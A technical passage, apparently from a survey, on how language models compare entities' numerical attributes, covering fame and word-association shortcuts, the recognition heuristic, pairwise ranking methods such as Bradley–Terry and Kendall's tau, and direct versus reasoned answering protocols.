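For rivers, even one cue is enough. Suppose a model always names the more famous river, and fame has a correlation of 0.5 with the log of length. If both follow normal distributions, the chance that the more famous river is longer is

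P(correct) = Φ(0.5d / √1.5)

where d is the gap between the log lengths in standard deviations. The model is right 53% of the time when d is 0.2 and 79% when d is 2. This curve has the same form as Dehaene's, although the model uses no lengths at all.

To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to measure more than the true gap. For each pair, sample the recalled values repeatedly, calculate the average gap g between their logs, and divide it by the combined spread of the two values to get z. Then measure the difference c in a cue such as fame, and fit

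log-odds of the first entity = αz + βg + γc

with the names in both orders to cancel position bias. If noisy recall explains the errors, z should do most of the predicting. If the model compares approximate magnitudes, g should predict the answers even when the recalled values hardly vary. If the model relies on the cue, c should matter among pairs with the same gap. The set needs both well-known and poorly known entities, because z and g are nearly proportional when all values have the same spread. It also needs close pairs in which the cue favours the smaller entity.

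Atomic numbers are good for distinguishing noisy recall from approximate magnitudes. Tungsten is number 74 and osmium is 76. A model that reliably recalls both numbers and compares them exactly should always choose osmium as the element with the higher number, while a model with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would do so only 54% of the time.

A stored ordering can also produce a distance effect. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, taught people new symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, then asked them to choose the larger of two symbols. If the effect came from the values, 3 and 7 should have been four times as far apart as 2 and 3, but the reaction times were consistent with 3 and 7 being next to each other in the order. Distance in rank explained 79% of the variation in average reaction times between pairs, compared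 with 54% for distance in value.

Psychologists still disagree about what the effects show in people. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, found that the size effect for number symbols depended mainly on how often people had seen each symbol. If both effects came from one scale that follows Weber's law, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, found this correlation for dots but generally not for written numbers, although it did appear there among participants who clearly showed both effects.

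An evaluator can also use the uneven gaps in real rankings to test a language model. In the 2020 US census, Houston, Phoenix and Philadelphia ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by population. Houston had about 43% more residents than Phoenix, while Phoenix and Philadelphia differed by less than 1%. A model that compares populations should find the first pair much easier than the second, while a model that knows only the ranking should find them about equally hard, because both pairs are one step apart.

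## Popularity, word association and other shortcuts

France covers about 552,000 square kilometres and Brazil about 8.5 million. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted how often each name appears in the text that trained OLMo-2, an open model family. They found France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that always named the more familiar country as the larger would get this pair wrong. It would get most other pairs right, because larger countries tend to appear in text more often. Across 215 countries and territories, the logs of mentions and area have a correlation r of 0.62. If both logs follow normal distributions, the more frequently mentioned country is the larger one in a share

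P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of random pairs, which comes to about 71%.

Fame isn't always a good guide to which item has the higher value. In the pairs used by Lehmann and colleagues, the more famous river was longer 61% of the time, but the more famous building was taller only 50% of the time. The more famous chemical element had the higher atomic number just 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the best known.

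### The recognition heuristic in people

People make similar guesses. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although about half of them had never heard of San Antonio. (San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego, so the same guess would now be wrong.)

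Their explanation is the recognition heuristic: if a person recognizes one of two objects and not the other, the person infers that the recognized one has the higher value. How well this works depends on the recognition validity,

α = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of pairs on which the rule gives the right answer and W the number on which it gives the wrong one, counting only pairs with one recognized object. The rule beats guessing if α is above 1/2. It also beats whatever else the person knows if α is above β, the person's accuracy on pairs where both objects are familiar.

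Suppose someone recognizes 50 of 100 cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,500 contain one recognized city, 1,225 contain two and 1,225 contain none. The expected score is

(2,500 × 0.8 + 1,225 × 0.6 + 1,225 × 0.5) / 4,950 = 0.68

Someone who recognizes all 100 cities and has the same β scores only 60%, because the rule never applies.

Recognizing a city's name is a clue to its size because newspapers write more about large cities. For German cities, the number of articles in the *Chicago Tribune* correlated 0.70 with population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognized the name. Recognition correlated less strongly with population, at 0.60. Essen and Dortmund, for example, are large but got little coverage, and few people recognized them.

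In one experiment, American students followed the rule on 90% of the pairs of German cities where it applied. In another, students learned that some cities they recognized had no major-league soccer team, a sign of a smaller population, and still chose those cities over unfamiliar ones 92% of the time. Richter and Spaeth nevertheless argued that no experiment had shown that people ignore what else they know about the recognized object. Goldstein and his coauthors later wrote in a review that people follow recognition more often when it is a reliable guide to the right answer.

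Both names usually appear in a language model's training data, so this yes-or-no rule doesn't apply directly. The model could use a graded version, which picks the item whose name appears more often as the larger.

### Counting names in training data

Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers usually measure fame by Wikipedia page views. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names directly, because the data behind the OLMo 3 models is public. They indexed 7.4 trillion tokens, about 27 terabytes of text, and counted every appearance of an entity's name or of an alias that refers only to that entity. For each of five entity types (people, places, organizations, works of art and products), they took 5,000 random entities and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the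 fewest, for a total of 2,000.

They then asked two models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. The table gives rank correlations with the number of mentions, averaged over the five types.

| Entities | Page views | OLMo-3-7B's ranking | OLMo-3.1-32B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Most mentioned | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |
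| Least mentioned | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |

The correlations in the top row are high partly because the sample leaves out everything between the two extremes. Within each extreme, the models' rankings correlated more strongly with the mention counts than page views did. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' popularity judgments come mainly from training data rather than from popularity in the world. But all of their correlations are with the number of mentions, so it's hard to say whether the models' rankings follow mentions more closely than page views. The questions were also about popularity itself, so the results don't show that a model uses popularity to judge length or population.

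The counts also contain errors. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found that when a search for a name returns many passages, as few as 27% may be about the right entity. A count for the Amazon River, for example, could include passages about the company.

### Isolating one cue

Lehmann and colleagues measured fame by page views. Given the weak correlations in the table, page views are probably a rough measure of what their models had read, and a rough measure tends to understate the effect of fame.

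For word association, they used a published set of word vectors, lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. For each attribute they averaged the vectors of five words for high values, such as "longest" and "deep" for rivers, and five for low values, such as "shortest" and "shallow". An entity's score is

score(e) = cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻)

where e is the entity's vector, v⁺ and v⁻ are the two averages, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A high score means that the name lies towards the "long" words. This cue can mislead. It favours the Mystic River (113 km) over the Bega River (256 km).

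The effect of one cue is hard to see in ordinary pairs because the cues correlate with each other and with the true order. The team therefore described every comparison by four yes-or-no features:

- P: the larger entity is also the more famous one.
- O: the larger entity comes first in the question.
- C: the larger entity has the higher word-association score.
- I: the model's stated values put the two entities in the right order.

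Four binary features have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For each prompt, the team counted the comparisons with the rarest combination and drew that many from each of the other 15. In this subset, the larger entity is the more famous one exactly half the time, whatever the values of the other three features.

Balancing discards most of the data. For OLMo2-32B, 4,032 of 18,643 river comparisons remained, but only 96 of 4,704 country comparisons did, because the model rarely put two countries' populations in the wrong order. With only 48 comparisons on each side, a cue with no effect could easily seem to raise or lower accuracy by a quarter. The averages over all ten attributes are therefore more reliable than the results for countries alone.

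The effect of a feature F is its risk ratio, a measure from epidemiology:

RR = (accuracy when F is true) / (accuracy when F is false)

Suppose a model gets 520 of 800 comparisons right (65%) when the larger entity is the more famous one, and 416 of 800 (52%) when it is the less famous one. The ratio of the two accuracies (RR) is 1.25. If another model gains the same 13 points from a starting accuracy of 80%, its RR is 93/80, or 1.16. RR can therefore be used to compare the effects of different cues within one model, but not to compare how much two models rely on a cue.

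### Which cues mattered

The order of the entities was the strongest surface cue. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association, in both small and large models. The ratio for the model's own values rose with model size, reaching about 1.5 in the largest models. In most of the small and mid-sized models, which entity came first mattered more than whether the model's stated values were in the right order.

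The ratios for fame probably overstate its effect, because the subset doesn't balance the gap between the true values. If famous rivers tend to be longer, pairs in which the more famous river is the longer one tend to have larger gaps, which make them easier for any method. Suppose a model ignores fame, compares two noisy lengths and is right on 75% of pairs overall. If lengths and fame follow normal distributions and the more famous river is longer in 61% of pairs, as it is here, the model would still have a fame ratio of about 1.05 in the balanced subset. With the 68% found for countries, the ratio would be about 1.08. A ratio of 1.25 is well above these values, but a ratio of 1.1 may be due more to easy pairs than to fame.

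The ratio for the model's own values has the same problem. If the model made its comparisons independently of the values it stated, its ratio would be about 1.15, because pairs with wrongly ordered values tend to be close. The observed ratio of 1.5 is considerably higher.

Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that cues they didn't measure could matter, and they calculate how strong such a cue would have to be. The E-value,

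E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need with both the cue and the correct answer to explain the whole effect. Order had an E-value of 3.28 for Qwen3-1.7B, which is hard to explain away. Fame and word association had E-values of only about 1.1 to 1.6. The size of the gap is one factor that could account for part of them, and the team had the data to include it.

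### Predicting choices from cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues built the cue-based predictor mentioned earlier as a logistic regression,

log-odds of choosing the first entity = b₀ + b₁F + b₂W

where F shows whether the first entity is more famous and W whether it has the higher word-association score. The constant b₀ captures any preference for a position. They fitted it separately for every model, prompt and attribute, and tested it on comparisons left out of the fitting.

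This predictor was right about OLMo2-7B's choices 70% of the time, and 81% of the time for countries. Judging by the table, Qwen3-32B doesn't seem to rely heavily on shortcuts, although the predictor was still right about its choices 65% of the time.

| Attribute | More famous entity is larger | Higher word-association score is larger | Predictor right about Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number | 24% | 50% | 75% |
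| Building height | 50% | 55% | 64% |
| City population | 63% | 61% | 68% |
| Country population | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| Mountain elevation | 56% | 52% | 64% |
| Social media followers | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| Pepper spiciness | 61% | 58% | 57% |
| River length | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Stadium capacity | 65% | 51% | 69% |
| University enrollment | 61% | 55% | 62% |

A model that always answered correctly would be fairly predictable from these cues, because the cues correlate with the truth. For elements, a regression that predicted such a model would name the less famous one as having the higher atomic number would be right 76% of the time. With the better cue for each attribute, a regression would predict a perfect model's choices about 62% of the time on average. Qwen3-32B's 65% is only slightly higher. The 70% for OLMo2-7B is better evidence of shortcuts, although much of it probably comes from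 that model's strong position bias.

The team then sorted every answer by whether it matched the model's stated values and whether it matched the predictor.

| Matches the stated values | Matches the predictor | Explanation by Lehmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model used its numbers |
| Yes | Yes | Either numbers or cues |
| No | Yes | The model used surface cues |
| No | No | Noise or an unknown cue |

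When the cues and a model's own numbers disagreed, the smallest models more often followed the cues, and the largest more often followed their numbers. Few answers fell in the bottom row, where an answer matches neither prediction, and the researchers take this to mean that numbers and cues together explain most answers. But random answers would rarely fall there either, because with only two possible answers, an answer can miss both predictions only when the predictions agree. If they agree on 60% of pairs, a model that answered at random would land in the bottom row 30% of the time, and numbers and cues would seem to explain the other 70% of its answers.

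### Whether larger models choose their method

Lehmann and colleagues next looked at the pairs where the numbers and the cues disagreed. They compared the pairs on which a model followed its numbers with those on which it followed the cues, using an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (mean when following numbers − mean when following cues) / (typical standard deviation within the two groups)

For the gap between the logs of the two stated values, d rose from about 0.04 in models with one billion parameters to about 0.79 in models with 32 billion. If the gaps are normally distributed, a random pair from the first group has a larger gap than a random pair from the second 51% of the time at d = 0.04 and 71% of the time at d = 0.79. The large models also tended to follow the cues when their stated values were inaccurate. The researchers conclude that larger models compare more accurately than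 smaller models with equally accurate values because they are better at choosing when to rely on those values.

A model could show this pattern by always adding up the same two kinds of evidence, fame and recalled lengths, without choosing between methods. Suppose fame favours the wrong river by 1 in log-odds. If the recalled lengths are far apart, they might favour the right river by 3, and the model would answer correctly. If they are close, they might favour it by only 0.5, and the model would pick the more famous river. In a small model that gives almost no weight to the lengths, the size of the gap would make little difference, as observed.

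Noisy recall would also produce the pattern. It leads to contradictions mostly when the stated values are close or unstable, and every contradiction on these pairs would count as following the cues. So a large d shows that the comparisons depend on something related to the values, but it isn't evidence of a decision about which method to use.

A model that relies on a stored ordering of rivers, rather than on their lengths, also compares two rivers more easily when they are far apart in the ordering. Such rivers would tend to have very different stated lengths, so the four-way classification would attribute the resulting answers to numerical knowledge.

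### When a shortcut is a good guess

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that relying on a shortcut may be rational when a model's values are poor. The condition resembles Goldstein and Gigerenzer's. When the values and fame point to different rivers, the better guess is whichever is right more often on pairs of that kind. If their errors are independent, the proper weight for a cue with validity v is

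weight = ln(v / (1 − v))

Choosing the more famous river is right on 61% of the pairs, which gives fame a weight of 0.45. Recalled values that are right 85% of the time have a weight of 1.73, so a model should always follow them over fame, and doing so is right on 78% of the pairs where the two disagree. If the model's values for obscure rivers are right only 55% of the time, their weight is 0.20. The model should then follow fame, which is right on 56% of the disagreements. Position has a weight of zero because the evaluator asks about each pair in both orders, so the model should never use it.

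The models don't seem to have met this condition. When the Qwen3 models answered without written reasoning and followed the cues against the stated values, they were right less than half the time. There were only two options, so the values were right on most of these pairs. The way the values were selected and read made them look somewhat more accurate than they were, but the result still suggests that the models used shortcuts too often.

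Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, using factual questions with four possible answers rather than comparison questions. In one version all three wrong answers were more famous than the right one, and in another they were all less famous. The table gives accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts.

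| Model | Wrong answers more famous | Wrong answers less famous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The fame of the wrong answers made almost no difference to three of the four small models, and Gemma-2-9B did slightly better when they were famous. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous answer with little connection to the question is easier to rule out. The two commercial models, both from 2025, lost about nine points when the wrong answers were famous, and it's unclear why they were more affected.

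The paper finds a strong bias in all of these models, but it relies partly on measures that the test's design makes extreme. For example, five of the small models were given multiple-choice versions of questions they had already answered correctly without options, and every wrong option was more famous than the correct answer. The models got only 52% right, and in 99.8% of their errors they chose a more famous answer, but the design meant that nearly all errors had to be of this kind. To show that fame caused the errors, the researchers would need to compare the 52% with accuracy on the same questions when the wrong options were less famous.

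### How training produces the fame shortcut

Chan and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a cause, because they changed the training data. They trained small models (163 million parameters) on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with varying amounts of sentences that correctly compared two countries. At regular intervals during training, they measured how well a model's choices could be predicted from the frequencies and positions of the two names and the countries' true areas.

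Frequency mattered most at first, and its influence peaked after about 200 training steps. When comparison sentences made up 0.01% of the data or less, position then mattered most for the rest of training. At 0.1%, the true areas began to predict the choices after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% they did so within the first 1,000 steps and position never dominated.

The team then selected ordinary text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The early effect of frequency became much weaker, and nearly disappeared when the comparison sentences were balanced too. Uneven frequencies in the data therefore seem to cause the shortcut. But the selection also changed the text's topics, for instance by removing passages on American politics, so frequency wasn't the only difference.

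The same order of stages appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text alone. When comparing countries by area, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never moved past the stage of choosing by position. The true areas began to predict the 13-billion version's choices after about a trillion training tokens, and the 32-billion version's after about 400 billion.

At the earliest available point in the 32-billion model's training, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier entity, where naming the more frequent one is usually wrong. At that stage, the model seems to produce common names whatever the question, rather than infer that a famous country must be large. Lehmann and colleagues can't separate these two tendencies, because they fitted their regression to each prompt separately and reported only its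 accuracy. Comparing the sign of b₁ between questions about the larger and the smaller entity would show which tendency a model has.

Chan and colleagues say that in the last stage the model uses the correct algorithm, which is to retrieve two values and compare them. To rule out memorized comparisons, they left a fifth of the country pairs out of the comparison sentences, and the true areas still predicted the small model's choices on those pairs. But the added sentences showed only which country was larger, so the small model may have learned a stored ordering, as Singh's networks did, instead of retrieving and comparing areas.

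## Building a full ranking from pairwise answers

A cycle test shows whether a model's answers fit a single ranking. An evaluator can also build the ranking that best fits the answers and compare it with the true order, the order of the recalled values or a ranking by fame. The common methods for building this ranking handle cycles differently.

### Three methods

The simplest method is to ask about every pair and rank the entities by their number of wins. This is often called the Copeland method (*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2015). If asking about every pair is impractical, the evaluator can ask about a random sample and rank entities by their share of wins. However, an entity that happens to be compared mostly with high-ranking ones will then rank too low.

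The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of opponents. It gives each entity a score s and assumes that

P(a beats b) = exp(s_a) / (exp(s_a) + exp(s_b))

so the log-odds of a over b are simply s_a − s_b. This is Thurstone's simplest case with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. The evaluator chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. At the best fit, every entity's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

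wins of a = sum over opponents b of m_ab × P(a beats b)

where m_ab is the number of times the model compared a and b. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, a higher score always means more expected wins, so the model produces the same order as counting wins. It is more useful when the data are incomplete. It treats a cycle as a chance upset and moves the scores of the entities closer together.

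If the answers are perfectly consistent, the top-ranked entity wins every comparison. Raising its score then always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. A small penalty on large scores solves this.

The third method is to run an ordinary sorting algorithm and use the language model for the comparisons. Quicksort picks one entity as a pivot, compares all the others with it, splits them into those above and those below, and repeats this within each group. It assumes that the answers are transitive, so it never compares an entity above the pivot with one below. It therefore can't detect cycles, and the final order can depend on the choice of pivots.

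| Method | 100 entities | 1,000 entities | Effect of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins, all pairs | 4,950 questions | 499,500 questions | Entities tend to tie |
| Bradley–Terry, 30 comparisons per entity | 1,500 | 15,000 | Scores move closer together |
| Quicksort, on average | about 650 | about 11,000 | Hidden, but the order depends on the pivots |

Mozafari and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry models to answers about every pair in sets of 400 entities, which took about 4.8 million prompts in total. They calculated that sets of 5,000 would have taken about 750 million.

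### Kendall's tau and a worked example

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose there are no ties and a ranking puts a share a of the pairs in the true order. The remaining share, 1 − a, is in the wrong order, so

τ = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

A tau of 0.8 therefore means 90% of pairs are in the right order. A random ranking has an average tau of 0, and a fully reversed one has −1.

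A model compares the lengths of five rivers in pairs. From longest to shortest, they are the Danube, the Rhine, the Elbe, the Seine and the Thames. The model answers nine of the ten pairs correctly but picks the Seine as longer than the Rhine. Since it also puts the Rhine above the Elbe and the Elbe above the Seine, this one error creates a cycle. The Danube has four wins, the Thames has none, and the other three rivers have two each.

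| Method | Order, longest first | τ with the true order |
|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | Danube; Rhine, Elbe and Seine tied; Thames | 0.84 |
| Quicksort, Elbe as pivot | Danube, Rhine, Elbe, Seine, Thames | 1.0 |
| Quicksort, Rhine as pivot | Danube, Seine, Rhine, Elbe, Thames | 0.6 |
| Quicksort, Seine as pivot | Danube, Elbe, Seine, Rhine, Thames | 0.6 |

Quicksort gets a perfect score with the Elbe as pivot because it never compares the Rhine with the Seine. With either of those two as pivot, it uses the wrong answer and puts a second pair in the wrong order as well. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same three-way tie as counting wins. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) has an example with the same pattern, in which the Copeland method puts one country first, three tied in the middle and one last.

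The 0.84 comes from a version of tau that allows for ties,

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. Here it is 7/√(10 × 7).

If the model had instead put the Elbe above the Rhine, its neighbour in the correct ranking, there would have been no cycle, and all three methods would have returned the same slightly wrong order, with a tau of 0.8.

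### Averaging removes noise but not bias

In a larger set, each entity's position depends on many answers, so random errors largely cancel out, but errors that always favour the same entities remain. If fame adds a constant amount to the evidence for an entity in every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model includes that amount in the entity's score.

The 215 countries and territories discussed earlier can illustrate the difference. In about 71% of pairs from that set, the more frequently mentioned place is also the larger one. Suppose one model answers according to the true areas but gets 37% of answers wrong at random. Another model picks the more frequently mentioned place, except in 20% of answers, chosen at random, where it picks the other. The evaluator asks each model about every pair once and counts each place's wins.

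| | Follows area | Follows fame |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that are right | 63% | 63% |
| Pairs in the right order after counting wins | 87% | 71% |
| τ with the true order | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Agreement between two rankings from separate runs | 82% | 93% |

The two models are equally accurate on single questions, but only the first produces a good ranking. If the evaluator repeated the questions many times, the first model's ranking would approach 100% accuracy, while the second's, which is based on fame, would stay at 71%. The fame ranking is also more reproducible, so an evaluator who judged the rankings by their stability would pick the wrong one.

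To detect this, the evaluator can correlate the ranking built from the comparisons with the true order, the order implied by the model's recalled values, and popularity. In the example, the fame-driven ranking has a tau of about 0.90 with fame and 0.42 with area. The other ranking has a tau of about 0.4 with fame and 0.74 with area.

These three reference orders also correlate with one another. Kendall's partial tau removes the part of a correlation that a third ranking z can explain:

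τ_xy·z = (τ_xy − τ_xz τ_yz) / √((1 − τ_xz²)(1 − τ_yz²))

Fame and area are correlated in this set, with a tau of about 0.43. Controlling for fame reduces the correlation between the fame-driven ranking and the true areas from 0.42 to about 0.08. A ranking that still correlates strongly with the recalled values after this adjustment can't be based on fame alone, though it could still come from a stored ordering.

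### Values or comparisons

If the goal is an accurate ranking, the evaluator can skip the comparisons and sort the entities by the values the model recalls, which takes one question per entity. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches for use in databases. In the paper's first version, two OpenAI models from 2024 ordered 200 basketball players by height.

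| Method | τ, GPT-4o | τ, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Values, one player at a time | 0.925 | 0.716 |
| Values, several players at a time | 0.946 | 0.616 |
| Sorting small overlapping groups | 0.914 | 0.712 |
| Quicksort | 0.835 | 0.599 |
| Quicksort with three votes | 0.839 | 0.518 |

In the last method, the program compares each player with the pivot and with two players it has already placed on the other side of the pivot. A player who is shorter than the pivot should also be shorter than anyone ranked above the pivot. The program follows the majority of the three answers, which can overrule an answer that would create a cycle. This made little difference to GPT-4o's score and lowered GPT-4o mini's.

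Ranking players by their recalled heights worked best for both models, but the sorting method accounts for much of the gap. When the models sorted overlapping groups of eight players (four for GPT-4o mini), the ranking was almost as good as the one from heights recalled one at a time. Ties may also have helped the recalled heights. Many players have the same height to the nearest inch, and a comparison sort has to put them in some order. If 8% of pairs tie in the true heights, the τ_b of a ranking without ties cannot exceed √0.92, or 0.96, while values that include the ties can reach 1.

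A later version of the paper tested Llama-3.1 70B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sorting by the values the models gave again produced the best order for heights, and quicksort with three votes now always beat plain quicksort. For country populations, the difference between sorting by values and quicksort was small. GPT-5 mini scored 0.996 with values and 0.990 with three-vote quicksort, which means 99.8% and 99.5% of pairs were in the right order. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.98 with both methods, though it used web search to help find the values.

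Comparisons worked better for tasks without a stored value to recall. The models ranked text passages by relevance for 54 search queries, and their rankings were scored from 0 to 1, with extra weight on the top ten places. Methods that rated each passage scored about 0.60 to 0.66, while comparison methods scored 0.68 to 0.72. The results on party positions were similar, since the models also lacked good values there but could often name the right party.

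Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, reached a different result for values. Their benchmark of database operations includes ordering rows by criteria such as popularity. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. The table gives tau only for the rows that each method correctly placed among the top k, so the figures aren't comparable with those for whole rankings.

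| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cost per query, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one prompt | 0.937 | 0.884 | 0.865 | $0.002 |
| Counting wins, all pairs | 0.907 | 0.892 | 0.914 | $0.182 |
| Quicksort | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.871 | $0.021 |
| Score from 0 to 100 for each row | 0.658 | 0.588 | 0.706 | $0.011 |

Scoring came last because, when the criterion was vague, the models often gave many rows nearly the same score, such as 80 or 90. This doesn't contradict the results on heights and populations, which have definite values that a model can recall.

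Su and colleagues recommend putting the whole list in one prompt, partly because they found that comparisons often formed cycles and that sorting could spread the resulting errors. The table supports their concern about sorting, since counting wins had a higher tau than quicksort for all three models. It gives less reason to avoid comparisons altogether, because counting wins also had a higher tau than the single prompt for two of the models, though it cost about 90 times as much or more. A single list can't be used to check consistency, because it can't contain a cycle.

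The number of answers used to place each entity also affects how well a ranking method does. Mozafari and colleagues also asked their two models to score each entity's popularity directly, from 0 to 1,000. These scores matched the number of mentions in the training data less closely than the rankings from comparisons did, with a rank correlation 0.12 lower for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.04 lower for the 32-billion-parameter one. But each score was an average of three replies, while each entity's place in the comparison ranking was based on comparisons with 399 others, with at least three replies per pair. Comparisons may have done better mainly because they averaged out more noise.

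### Training models to rank

Earlier language models often couldn't rank entities well when asked directly, so researchers needed other methods. In *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023), Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert ranked 590 foods by the probability that GPT-3 gave to the word "sweet" after a phrase such as "apple tastes". The ranking from the largest version of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of trained tasters. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not produce a ranking of the full list.

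In *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024) trained four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on numerical attributes from Wikidata. In the pairwise version, a model answered questions such as "Is River Thames longer than Seine?" In the pointwise version, it scored each entity in response to questions such as "Is River Thames among the longest rivers?" During training, they treated the difference between two scores as the log-odds that one entity ranks above the other, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a network supplying the scores.

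| Test pairs | Pointwise models | Pairwise models | GPT-4, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entities, same attributes | 78.3–80.5% | 81.8–83.5% | 77.2% |
| New attributes | 58.7–61.4% | 61.6–68.0% | 78.3% |

Much of what the smaller models gained from training evidently applied only to the attributes they had practised.

The team also used a version of Llama3-8B trained on other subjects to rank the foods by six taste qualities. Ranking foods by their number of wins gave an average correlation with the tasters' ratings of 0.56 with five comparisons per food and 0.60 with thirty. The model was right on about 70% of taste pairs. If its errors had been independent and random, the correlation should have risen from about 0.47 to 0.79. Most of the remaining error must therefore have been shared across comparisons, perhaps partly because of errors in the ratings, so asking more questions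 would not have removed it.

*Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025), a later paper by the same team, ranks entities without comparing them in pairs. Its method turns an entity's name and a description such as "a very sweet food" into vectors and scores the entity by their dot product. This works poorly without training because the names and descriptions lie in different parts of the vector space. The team therefore trained the models to bring them together, using examples that included 123 properties and entities that have them.

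On two groups of Wikidata attributes, this vector method ordered 65.6% and 68.6% of pairs correctly with Llama3-8B. Pairwise training of the same model reached 64.8% and 58.6%, while GPT-4.1 reached 81.0% and 89.4% with no extra training. The vector method needs only one pass per entity and can't produce a cycle. But its score closely resembles the word-association cue that Lehmann and colleagues treated as a shortcut, so its rankings need the same check against popularity and recalled values.

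## Direct answers and answers given after stating both values

Most of the tests so far required the model to answer immediately. An evaluator can also let it write before answering, or put both values in the prompt. Comparing accuracy under these conditions helps to show whether wrong answers come from poor recall, poor comparison, or a failure to use recalled values in the comparison.

### Four protocols

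| Protocol | What the model is told | Step it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Reply with the name only | Recall and comparison together, with nothing written |
| Free reasoning | Reason as you like, then answer | Whether the model chooses to recall the values and use them |
| Values first | State both lengths, then name the longer river | Recall in writing, then comparison of the written values |
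| Values supplied | The prompt gives both lengths | Comparison alone |

Suppose a model comparing two lengths is right 60% of the time when it answers directly, 85% when it states both values first and 99% when the prompt supplies them. The model can evidently compare lengths it is given. The drop from 99% to 85% comes from recalling wrong values, and the drop from 85% to 60% comes from failing to use what it knows when it doesn't write the values down first.

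Supplying correct values, as in the study of party positions, also gives the model better facts. An evaluator can keep the model's knowledge constant by supplying the values it recalled itself. A model might also ignore the supplied lengths and answer from memory, which the evaluator can prevent by replacing the rivers' names with invented ones.

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested three small models on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" that depend on facts the question doesn't state. They asked the questions with and without those facts in the prompt.

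| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Direct, facts supplied | Reasoning, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.4% | 62.9% | 73.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 64.2% | 66.8% | 76.0% | 81.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 57.2% | 60.7% | 71.2% | 73.8% |

Supplying the facts raised direct accuracy by 12 to 14 points, while reasoning without them added only about 3. Part of the difficulty of StrategyQA is working out which facts matter, and supplying the facts removes that difficulty too. The relevant facts are obvious in a comparison of two rivers, so the benefit could be smaller.

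Letting a model reason freely can also give different results from instructing it to state the values. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions, with and without a request to think step by step, and concluded that the models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default. A model may therefore score low under free reasoning only because it didn't try to recall the values.

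### The synthetic biographies of 2023

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, reported the best-known case of a model that can recall two facts but can't compare them directly. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a major and four other attributes, and trained a small GPT-2 model on five differently worded biographies of each person. The model could then give nearly every birth date and 98% of the majors, including for people who appeared in none of its training questions.

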